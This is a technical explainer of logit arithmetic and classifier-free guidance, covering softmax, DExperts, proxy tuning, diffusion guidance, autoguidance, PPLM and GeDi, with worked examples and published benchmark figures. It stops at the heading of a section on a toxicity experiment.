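# Classifier-free guidance and logit arithmetic: steering language models by adding and subtracting predictions

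## Logits, probabilities and how two models' predictions are combined

A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Logit arithmetic is a family of methods for steering such a model while it writes, without retraining it. At each step, these methods take the model's scores for the possible next words, add the difference between two other sets of scores, and pick the next word from the result. The two sets may come from one model with and without a prompt, from a large model and a small one, or from a model before and after further training.

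One member of the family is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which takes a model's prediction with a condition, such as a prompt, and moves it further from the model's prediction without that condition. It was developed in 2021 for diffusion models, which generate images and don't score words. Researchers working on text arrived at nearly the same calculation that year. They have since used it to make models less toxic, to transfer the effects of training from a small model to a large one, and to look for hidden behaviour in models that others have trained.

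### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, give the example of the unfinished prompt "Hello wor". The tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits it into "Hello" (token 9906) and " wor" (token 4191). The finished word " world", with its leading space, has its own token.

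For every token in the vocabulary the model computes one number, the logit, which is a raw score for that token as the next one. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

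In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing each exponential by this total gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the text is complete.

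Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to each of the four logits multiplies every exponential, and therefore their total, by about 148, so the factor cancels. Only the gaps between logits matter: the gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable. Scores from different models can therefore be mixed even though their logits have no common zero point. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) states this property in the form most derivations use: a model's logit for a token equals the logarithm of the token's probability, plus a constant that depends on the text so far but not on the token. Working with logits therefore gives the same answer as working with log-probabilities.

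Multiplying the logits is another matter. Temperature, a setting on most language models, divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax, and so widens or narrows all the gaps at once. Jurafsky and Martin's toy example gives these probabilities:

| Token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
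| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it more evenly, but no temperature changes how the tokens rank. Most uses of logit arithmetic depend on its ability to change that ranking.

### Base models and fine-tuned models

Many of the cases compare two versions of one model. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, usually with one marked as better by people, and learns to produce the better kind. Developers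 may also train a model further on one subject or task, such as computer code. In this report, a fine-tuned model is a base model that has had any of this further training.

Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so anyone with both the original and fine-tuned models can run them on the same text and subtract the original's logits from the fine-tuned model's, token by token. The difference shows which tokens fine-tuning made more or less likely at each point in the text, and by how much.

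### Adding multiplies, subtracting divides

The exponential function turns sums into products, since exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b). Adding two models' logits and applying softmax therefore multiplies each token's two probabilities and rescales the products to sum to 1. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, named this a product of experts and contrasted it with the more familiar mixture, which takes a weighted average. If one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the plain averages are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The products are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

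In a product, a very low probability from either model is enough to make a token unlikely, whereas in an average, or mixture, a high probability from the other model can keep it likely. Hinton gives the example of narrow language experts, one enforcing agreement of tenses and another enforcing agreement in number between subject and verb. Each alone allows a great deal of nonsense, but their product leaves only the sentences that satisfy every expert's constraint. Unlike a mixture, a product can be sharper than the models that go into it.

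Subtracting logits divides probabilities, by the same algebra. Hinton's paper does not use division in this way, though a footnote in it leaves room for the step: a factor in the product need not be a probability as long as it is positive, and one divided by a probability is positive. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, put addition and subtraction together. They called the model with the wanted quality the expert and the model with the unwanted quality the anti-expert, and applied the difference between them to the model whose output they wished to steer, the target model:

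new logits = target + α × (expert − anti-expert)

In probabilities, the same rule reads:

new probability ∝ target × (expert ÷ anti-expert)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The softmax does the rescaling separately at each position in the text. The ratio in brackets multiplies the probability of each candidate token. If the expert and anti-expert give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and only the rescaling changes the target's probability. The ratio raises a token's probability if the expert gives it more probability than the anti-expert does, and lowers it if the expert gives it less.

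The weight α on the difference sets the strength of the steering. At α = 0 the target model's predictions are unchanged, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. In several methods the target is also the expert, so the rule simplifies to (1 + α) × target − α × anti-expert. Papers on classifier-free guidance usually write γ for 1 + α, so γ = 1 means no guidance.

The weights in the rule always add up to 1, because the rule adds the expert's logits and subtracts the anti-expert's with the same weight, α. An appendix to *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that weights like these leave the overall size of the logits unchanged on average, so temperature still controls how varied the text is, while α controls the contrast between the models. The separation is not perfect. If an anti-expert gave every token the same probability, subtracting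 it would remove only a constant and leave the target's logits multiplied by 1 + α, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Unlike multiplication, division can greatly boost an unlikely token when the denominator is small. At α = 1, a token with a probability of 0.0002 from the expert and 0.000001 from the anti-expert gets a multiplier of 200, although both probabilities are close to zero. Several methods therefore use a plausibility constraint, which discards tokens to which the stronger model assigns too little probability before any subtraction.

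### An example with three tokens

The following example uses invented numbers but follows the set-up in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024). Someone wants a fine-tuned version of a large base model but cannot afford the training or has no access to the weights. They do have a small model, in both its untuned and fine-tuned versions. The large fine-tuned model's logits would equal the large base model's logits plus the change from fine-tuning. Since that change is unknown, the method uses the change in the small model's logits instead. The large base model is called the target, the small tuned model the expert and the small untuned model the anti-expert.

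| Token | Large base | Small tuned | Small untuned | Ratio | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

At α = 1, the differences between the small models' log probabilities (−0.92, +0.69 and 0) are added to the large model's log probabilities (−0.51, −2.30 and −1.20), which gives −1.43, −1.61 and −1.20. Exponentiating these gives 0.24, 0.20 and 0.30, and dividing each by their sum, 0.74, gives the probabilities in the table. Multiplying the large model's probabilities (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3) by the small models' ratios (0.4, 2 and 1) gives the same result without logarithms. At α = 2, the ratios are squared first, to 0.16, 4 and 1.

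At α = 1, C is the most probable, although the large model ranked A first and the small tuned model ranked B first. Fine-tuning did not raise C's probability, since its ratio is exactly 1. C comes first because A lost more than half its weight and B, although doubled, started from only 0.1.

Liu, Han and colleagues point out that the same sum can be grouped differently, starting from the small tuned model's logits and adding the difference between the large model's logits and the small untuned model's. The multipliers are then 1.2 for A, 0.33 for B and 1.5 for C, and the products are again 0.24, 0.20 and 0.30. In this grouping, C comes out most likely because the large model assigns it 1.5 times the probability that the small untuned model does. Both explanations are correct, and at α = 1 they describe identical outputs.

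C has the highest score only when α is between about 0.76 and 1.58. Below that range the large model's choice, A, still ranks first, and above it the fine-tuning signal puts B first. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that C is a sensible output. C may be the answer a properly fine-tuned large model would have given, or it may rank first only because the fine-tuning signal counts against A and the large model's logits count against B. Only experiments can show how often each happens. Merchant and Levy, who use the rule to suppress a model's knowledge of later events when testing financial forecasts on past data, state that some choice of α and small models recovers the desired model exactly if its difference from the available model is linear in the logits. Otherwise the result is an approximation.

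### What the models must have in common

The subtraction works entry by entry, so entry 509 has to stand for the same token in every model. In OLMo 2 it is "ld". In a model with another tokenizer it could be a different token, and " world" might not be a single token, which would leave nothing to subtract from its logit. In the plain form of the method, the models must therefore share a vocabulary, but they can differ in developer, size and design. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* notes that companies often publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep its weights private, which makes it possible to build small models with the same vocabulary.

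Models with different vocabularies can now be combined, at least if they use the common type of tokenizer, though the process is slower. Hayase and colleagues convert each model's predictions about tokens into predictions about the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Bytes are the same for every model, so the logits again refer to the same options. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using the tuned and untuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama alone scored 55.3%, the small tuned model 51.9% and the combination 76.6%.

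Even with a common vocabulary, the subtraction may not isolate the right thing. The rule relies on cancelling whatever the expert and anti-expert have in common, and Merchant and Levy describe how this can fail. When a large model writes a numbered list of stock recommendations, the small models may predict a different layout after "1.", such as a ticker symbol or a bullet. The difference between their predictions at that step then reflects formatting or noise rather than the knowledge the user meant to add or remove.

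### How this differs from other ways of steering

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) sort the usual ways of adapting a model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Prompting changes the input. Activation steering changes the activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. Logit arithmetic leaves the target model's weights alone and acts after that model has finished its computation for the current token.

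In its survey of the field, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as simple but indirect, since a model can appear to follow an instruction without producing the requested property. Training gives strong control, but it requires data and computation, and the result applies to only one model. Editing activations avoids training, but it requires choosing the right layer of the network and can damage fluency or reasoning.

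Logit arithmetic adds computation during generation, because every model in the sum has to process the text. Merchant and Levy estimate that a target model with N parameters takes roughly 2N operations per token, rising to 2(N + 2n) with two helpers of n parameters each. For a target of 70 billion parameters and two helpers of 7 billion, that is a fifth more computation. The user also needs the target's logits, ideally for the whole vocabulary, but many commercial services provide only a few of them or none.

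## Classifier-free guidance in image diffusion models

Image diffusion models generate all parts of an image together, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Guidance adds and subtracts the network's predictions of that noise instead of logits. Otherwise the arithmetic is the same as for language models when the target model is also the expert.

### Noise and scores

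To train a diffusion model, developers mix real images with random amounts of noise and have a neural network predict the noise from the mixture. The training loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. To generate an image, a program called the sampler starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a small part of it and repeats at a slightly lower noise level, often for tens or hundreds of steps. Some samplers, such as DDPM, add a little fresh noise after each step. Others, such as DDIM, are deterministic, so the same starting noise always produces the same image.

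The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of noisy images at a given noise level. This density is high for plausible images and low for implausible ones. The score gives the direction in which to change the pixels to increase log p(x) fastest, and how steeply it rises. The estimate is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by the noise's standard deviation.

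A score is the slope of a log density, so scores combine as logits do. Adding scores multiplies their densities, and subtracting one divides by its density.

### Guidance with a classifier

The best image generators before 2021 were generative adversarial networks (GANs). Users could make a GAN's images better but less varied by narrowing the range of its random inputs. Diffusion models lacked this control, and the obvious equivalents, such as scaling up the scores or adding less noise during sampling, produced blurry images.

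Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, supplied the missing control with a second network. They trained a classifier to recognise the class c of an image at every level of noise, and at each sampling step they added the gradient of its log-probability to the score:

guided score = score + s × gradient of log p(c | x)

At a scale of s = 1, a model trained without class labels produced images that did not look like the intended class, although that scale should be enough in theory. The classifier gave these images a probability of about 50% for the class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the images convincing. A scale above 1 has the same effect as raising p(c | x) to the power s, which favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of the class.

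Dhariwal and Nichol measured the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with metrics that the later work also uses. The Inception score is high if an image classifier called Inception is confident about each generated image and the images together cover all the classes. It does not reward variety within a class, so a model that had memorised a few good pictures of each class would score well. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the same classifier's activations on generated and real images. Lower is better, and both poor images and missing variety raise it. Precision and recall measure these two faults separately. Precision is the fraction of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the fraction of real images that resemble generated ones.

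| Model, ImageNet 256×256 | Scale s | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
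| With class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guiding a model that already received the class label gave the best FID, a metric that depends on both image quality and variety. As guidance got stronger, precision and the Inception score kept improving while recall fell by half, and FID was best at an intermediate strength.

### Dropping the classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022) asked in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* whether the classifier was necessary. They objected to it partly on practical grounds, because it has to learn from noisy images and developers must therefore train an extra model rather than use an off-the-shelf one. They had presented a short version of the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021.

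"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" also raised the possibility that classifier guidance might have improved its FID and Inception scores by fooling classifiers rather than by making better pictures. Both metrics depend on a classifier, and following a classifier's gradient is a standard way to make adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a classifier.

Their replacement comes from Bayes' rule, which expresses a classifier in terms of two generative models:

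p(c | x) = p(x | c) × p(c) ÷ p(x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(c | x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c) − log p(x)

The term log p(c) does not depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient with respect to x. What remains is the conditional score minus the unconditional score. Substituting this for the classifier's gradient, and guiding a model that already has the condition with weight w, gives:

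guided = conditional + w × (conditional − unconditional) = (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional

Ho and Salimans's w is therefore α, and 1 + w is γ. The conditional prediction is both target and expert, and the unconditional prediction is the anti-expert. In terms of densities, the formula gives the score of

p(x | c) × (p(x | c) ÷ p(x))^w

after rescaling. This reweighted density favours images that are more probable under the condition than in general.

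One network can learn to predict noise both with and without a class label. During training, the program replaces the label with a "no label" marker in a random fraction of cases. Ho and Salimans tried fractions of 10%, 20% and 50%. The first two worked about equally well and 50% was consistently worse, so only a small part of the network's capacity is needed for predicting noise without a label.

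Each sampling step then runs as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise in the current image with the label.
2. It predicts the noise again without the label.
3. The sampler combines the predictions as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional.
4. It uses the combined prediction to remove some noise, as it would use an ordinary one.

The method requires changing about one line of code in training and one in sampling, but each sampling step then takes two passes through the network instead of one.

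### The ImageNet sweeps

Ho and Salimans varied w between 0 and 4 and generated 50,000 images at each setting. The table shows some of their results, with a 10% label-dropping rate at the smaller image size and 256 sampling steps at the larger.

| w | γ | FID, 64×64 | Inception score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception score, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
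| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improves both the Inception score and FID. More guidance keeps raising the Inception score but makes FID much worse, because the images of each class become clearer and more alike. Strongly guided images also have oversaturated colours.

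At 128×128 resolution, classifier-free guidance reached a best FID of 2.43, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier and about as many steps. But this comparison favors classifier-free guidance, which runs the large network twice per step. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans consider the fair comparison on speed, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's.

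The result partly answers the suspicion about metrics by showing that guidance can raise the Inception score and lower FID without following any classifier's gradient. The improvement therefore doesn't have to come from an attack on a classifier. But both metrics still depend on the Inception network, and they can give very different ratings to the same images, as they do at w = 4.

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls classifier-free guidance the dominant technique for improving conditional samples and a standard component of current diffusion models. *SWIFT* (2026) collects published results for ImageNet at 256×256, where guidance lowered the FID of DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27. The gain was smaller for REG, whose FID fell from 1.80 to 1.36.

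The benefit of guidance also depends on how a generator encodes images. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compared generators that use different encodings. Guidance lowered FID from 43.60 to 8.70 for raw pixels and from 15.98 to 3.19 for the compressed encoding SD-VAE. But every form of guidance made FID worse for images encoded as features from the vision model DINOv2.

### An example in one dimension

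A single number can stand in for an image. Suppose that with the condition, x follows a bell curve (a Gaussian density) with mean 1 and variance 1, and that without it, x has mean 0 and variance 2. The score of a Gaussian is (mean − x) ÷ variance, so the conditional score is 1 − x and the unconditional score is −x/2. At γ = 2, that is w = 1, the guided score is

2 × (1 − x) − (−x/2) = 2 − 1.5x

This is the score of another Gaussian. Its mean is 1.33, because the score is zero at x = 2 ÷ 1.5, and its variance is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

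The reweighted density thus has a mean above the conditional mean of 1 and a smaller variance than the conditional density. At x = 1 the conditional score is zero, but the unconditional score is −0.5, which points back towards the unconditional mean. Subtracting it pushes x further to the right. The variance falls because the conditional density is narrower than the unconditional density, so the ratio of the first to the second decreases on both sides of a peak.

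| γ | Mean of reweighted density | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 |

As γ grows, the mean approaches 2 and the variance approaches zero. The ratio p(x | c) ÷ p(x) peaks at x = 2. Very strong guidance therefore concentrates on the value most distinctive of the condition, which is one standard deviation from the condition's most typical value.

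### Where the derivation breaks down

Bayes' rule gives the gradient of a real classifier only if both scores are exact, and learned scores are not. The slopes of a true gradient add up to zero around any closed loop, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height. Nothing forces the outputs of an ordinary neural network to meet this condition, so the difference between two of them need not be the gradient of any classifier, as Ho and Salimans point out. They add that even a proper classifier derived from a generative model may be a poor one. They based the formula on Bayes' rule, but the justification for using it is experimental.

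A second problem remains even if the scores are exact. The guided score is the score of the reweighted density at each noise level, but the finished images do not follow the reweighted density, because reweighting two noisy densities gives a different result from adding noise to a reweighted one.

In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to the reweighted density at γ = 2 leaves its mean at 1.33 and raises its variance to 1.67. The sampler instead reweights the two original densities after the noise has raised their variances to 2 and 3, which produces a density with mean 1.5 and variance 1.5. At very high noise, the mean of the sampler's density approaches 2. Guidance therefore pushes samples too far to the right early on, and later steps only partly bring them back.

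In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solved the sampling equations exactly for Gaussians with these variances and means of zero. They found that guidance makes the two common samplers, which otherwise agree, produce different variances. Solving the same equations with a conditional mean of 1 gives the means in the table.

| Density at γ = 2 | Mean | Variance |
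|---|---|---|
| Conditional, for comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Reweighted | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Guided sampling with fresh noise (DDPM) | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| Guided sampling, deterministic (DDIM) | 1.62 | 0.50 |

In this example, guided samples overshoot more and vary less than samples from the reweighted density would, and the gap grows with the guidance strength. For large γ, the variance under the deterministic sampler shrinks exponentially, while the variance of the reweighted density shrinks only as 1/γ. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers nevertheless seem to behave similarly in practice, and they leave the reason as an open question.

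### What guided sampling does instead

Bradley and Nakkiran proved that, for the sampler that adds fresh noise, guided sampling in the limit of very small steps is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step for the conditional density and a correction towards the reweighted density at that noise level. The correction is a single step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample a little along the score and adds a little noise. Langevin dynamics would converge to the desired density if it ran for long enough, but here the noise level changes after each step. The correction uses a strength of 2γ − 1, not γ.

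Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact expression for the deterministic sampler. The density of the finished images is the reweighted density multiplied by a correction, which depends on the whole path from noise to image:

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) × accumulated squared difference between the two scores along the path)

For γ above 1, the correction makes an image less likely if the conditional and unconditional scores differed strongly along the path to it. In the Gaussian example, the correction is a bell curve centred near x = 2.5, which moves the mean from 1.33 to 1.62. For real images, the correction has no such simple form, because computing it means following each path.

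With a constant guidance strength, the noisiest steps contribute far more to the correction than the others. Jiang and Ma used the expression to design a schedule that evens out these contributions. On three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the schedule reduced oversaturation at high strengths and gave a better balance of quality and variety.

None of this explains which features of an image guidance changes. Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, studied that question in a simplified diffusion model whose predictions are linear functions of the noisy image. There, the effect of guidance splits into:

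- a mean shift, which moves samples approximately towards the mean of the class;
- a positive contrastive component, which amplifies features specific to the class;
- a negative contrastive component, which suppresses features common in images generally.

The contrastive components come from contrastive principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds directions in which one dataset varies more than a background dataset. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark of papers that inspired later research, lists the 2018 paper on the technique by Abid and colleagues as the key inspiration. In the one-dimensional example, guidance reduces the variation because the class varies less than images in general, but the same algebra increases the variation in any direction where the class varies more.

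Li and colleagues found that real, nonlinear diffusion models behave much like the linear model over a broad range of noise levels. The two diverge at low noise, where a sampler fills in fine details, so the linear account is better supported for an image's broad structure than for these details.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues analysed a case that the linear model cannot represent, in which the images of one class form several clusters (*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2026). They modelled the unconditional prediction as a single broad Gaussian, reasoning that unconditional models are in practice much cruder than conditional ones. Under this assumption, guidance magnifies what distinguishes each cluster from the general average and concentrates samples around the image that the sampler reaches from a starting noise of zero. The concentration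 has a limit, so some variety survives at any guidance strength.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose images split almost evenly without guidance, for example between subjects facing left and right. As γ rose, more of the 512 images per prompt matched the side shown in the zero-noise image, but some still showed the other side. They acknowledge that their theoretical model gives the unconditional density the same spread as each cluster, although the unconditional density should be much wider.

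Other results depend just as much on their assumptions. Pfrommer and colleagues' survey of the theory includes a proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that, when classes have sharp boundaries, strong guidance can pile samples up at the edge of a class rather than at its centre. It also includes an analysis by Pavasovic and colleagues of two clusters in many dimensions, where the overshoot and the loss of variance disappear as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Theorists now agree that guided sampling does not sample from the reweighted density. They have exact answers for a few idealised cases but no general description that is easy to compute.

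### Autoguidance

The theory so far mostly assumes that the scores are exact and examines how guidance distorts the density. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that guidance could also help by reducing the errors of an imperfect network. Karras, Aittala and colleagues argued in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) that much of the gain in image quality comes from this reduction in error.

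Karras and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on an artificial two-dimensional dataset with two branching classes. Without guidance, it produced many points outside the region where the data lay, the equivalent of broken images. They attribute these outliers to the training loss, which penalises a model heavily for missing any training example, so a network with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely.

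Classifier-free guidance removed the outliers, but it also left whole branches of the chosen class without samples. The unconditional prediction has to cover every class and usually gets only a small share of the training, so it spreads probability even more widely than the conditional prediction does. Dividing the conditional prediction by it favours the region where the conditional prediction is concentrated, which is close to the real data. On this account, guidance improves samples because the unconditional prediction is less accurate, while the missing label only reduces their variety.

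Autoguidance keeps the bad prediction and restores the label. The anti-expert is a smaller or less trained version of the same model, with the same condition and the same training data:

guided = γ × good model − (γ − 1) × bad model

Karras and colleagues expect that where the two models differ, the weaker one makes the same kind of error as the stronger one, only larger, so the difference between their predictions points towards a better image.

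They tested this on EDM2, then the leading family of models on ImageNet, and searched for the best settings for each method. For the small model, EDM2-S, at 512×512, the guiding model was one size smaller and had one sixteenth as much training. The table also includes a variant that applies classifier-free guidance only at intermediate noise levels.

| FID | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Same, intermediate noise only | Autoguidance |
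|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512×512 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512×512 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, 64×64 | 1.58 | 1.48 | not tested | 1.01 |
| EDM2-S, 512×512, no labels | 11.67 | not applicable | not applicable | 3.86 |

The scores of 1.25 and 1.01 were records at the time. The last row is the most informative because classifier-free guidance cannot help a model that has no condition to remove. There, using the difference between a good and a bad model's predictions was enough to turn images that were almost all unusable into much better ones.

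Reducing the guiding model's training helped more than reducing its size. A full-size guiding model with less training gave an FID of 1.51, whereas a smaller, fully trained one gave 2.13. Both scores were better than that of ordinary classifier-free guidance.

In another experiment, Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged a good model. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal signals, worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98 at 5% and to 15.00 at 10%. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also worked between versions with two levels of extra input noise, but it did not help at all when one model had dropout and the other had input noise. The anti-expert therefore has to share the expert's weaknesses. Artificially damaged models could not guide an undamaged one either, because its errors are of a different kind.

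Training the guiding model adds little to the total training, 3.6% for EDM2-S and about 11% for EDM2-XXL. Finding a suitable guiding model can be harder, because the developers of large text-to-image generators rarely publish smaller or earlier versions. DeepFloyd IF did come in several sizes, and Karras and colleagues used it to produce sample images in which autoguidance preserved more of the original style and complexity than classifier-free guidance, but they gave no measurements. They also noted that autoguidance resembles contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small language model's predictions from a large one's.

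Later work has built on autoguidance more than it has surpassed it. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) takes the guiding signal from inside the main model and reports an FID of 0.99 for EDM2-S at 64×64, against 1.01 for autoguidance. *C²FG* (2026) varies the guidance strength over the sampling steps, which lowered autoguidance's FID from 1.044 to 1.028 in its own runs. These differences are very small. According to *SWIFT*, how a paper picks class labels for its test images can alone change FID by about 0.1. Autoguidance itself has a larger effect, which has carried over to newer models. It lowered the published FID of SFD-XXL, a diffusion model in *SWIFT*'s list, from 2.38 to 1.04 at 256×256.

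*Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) combined autoguidance with a second guidance method to generate 512×512 images without labels. This improved a distance based on DINOv2 features by 10% but made FID moderately worse.

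## DExperts: small tuned models that steer a larger one

Work on text began earlier than work on images and went through much the same stages. Researchers first steered language models with a classifier's gradients, then replaced the classifier with a pair of generative predictions. In 2021 they dropped the classification step and added the difference between two models' logits directly. They usually wanted to control a text's topic or sentiment, or to stop models trained on web pages from producing abuse.

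### PPLM: gradients from a classifier

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined GPT-2, an OpenAI model that they used in its 345-million-parameter version, with a small classifier for an attribute such as positive sentiment. Their method, PPLM, aims to sample from

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

The classifier can be a list of topic words or a single trained layer. For each new token, PPLM calculates which change to the activations stored for the earlier text would raise the classifier's probability for the attribute. It shifts the activations in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and then samples the token. Pushing only towards the attribute soon produces nonsense that the classifier still scores highly, so PPLM also keeps the altered predictions close to the original ones.

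Human raters judged 46.9% of the texts steered with PPLM to be on the intended topic, compared with 11.1% of GPT-2's unsteered texts. On trigger phrases designed to provoke racist output, PPLM cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%. PPLM's main drawback is that it is slow, because each token takes several forward and backward passes through the model.

### GeDi: Bayes' rule instead of a classifier

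Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, obtained the class probabilities from a second language model. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on labelled texts, each with a code at the start for the wanted or the unwanted class. The resulting model can predict the next token under either code. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(wanted | text) = p(text | wanted) ÷ (p(text | wanted) + p(text | unwanted))

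An ordinary classifier would have to process each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary separately. GeDi scores them all with two passes through the small model, one per code. It then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the class probability raised to a power above 1, and discards some of the tokens with low class probabilities. Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

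Comparing two codes also removes what they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained one of their models on film reviews. When that model continued the openings of book chapters itself, raters thought 61% of its positive passages resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it only guided GPT-2 XL. Both codes make film vocabulary likely, so the comparison largely cancels that vocabulary and keeps the sentiment. In a separate test, GeDi lowered the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality.

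GeDi is already close to logit arithmetic. If r is the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two codes, the class probability is r ÷ (1 + r). This is nearly r when r is small, but approaches 1 when r is large. GeDi therefore penalises tokens that suit the unwanted class much more than it rewards tokens that suit the wanted one.

### The DExperts rule

Liu and colleagues published DExperts in May 2021. It uses the ratio itself, taken for the next token alone, and gets the two probabilities from two separately fine-tuned models. Each token is then generated as follows:

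1. The target model computes its logits, and the program keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This cut-off is called nucleus sampling.
2. The expert and the anti-expert compute their logits for the same text.
3. The program adds α × (expert − anti-expert) to the logits of the remaining tokens, applies softmax and samples one.

The cut in the first step is an early form of the plausibility constraint.

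Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". In their toy example, a model fine-tuned on toxic comments gives "her" more weight than "his", so the difference lowers the score of "her". Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would miss the problem.

### The toxicity experiment

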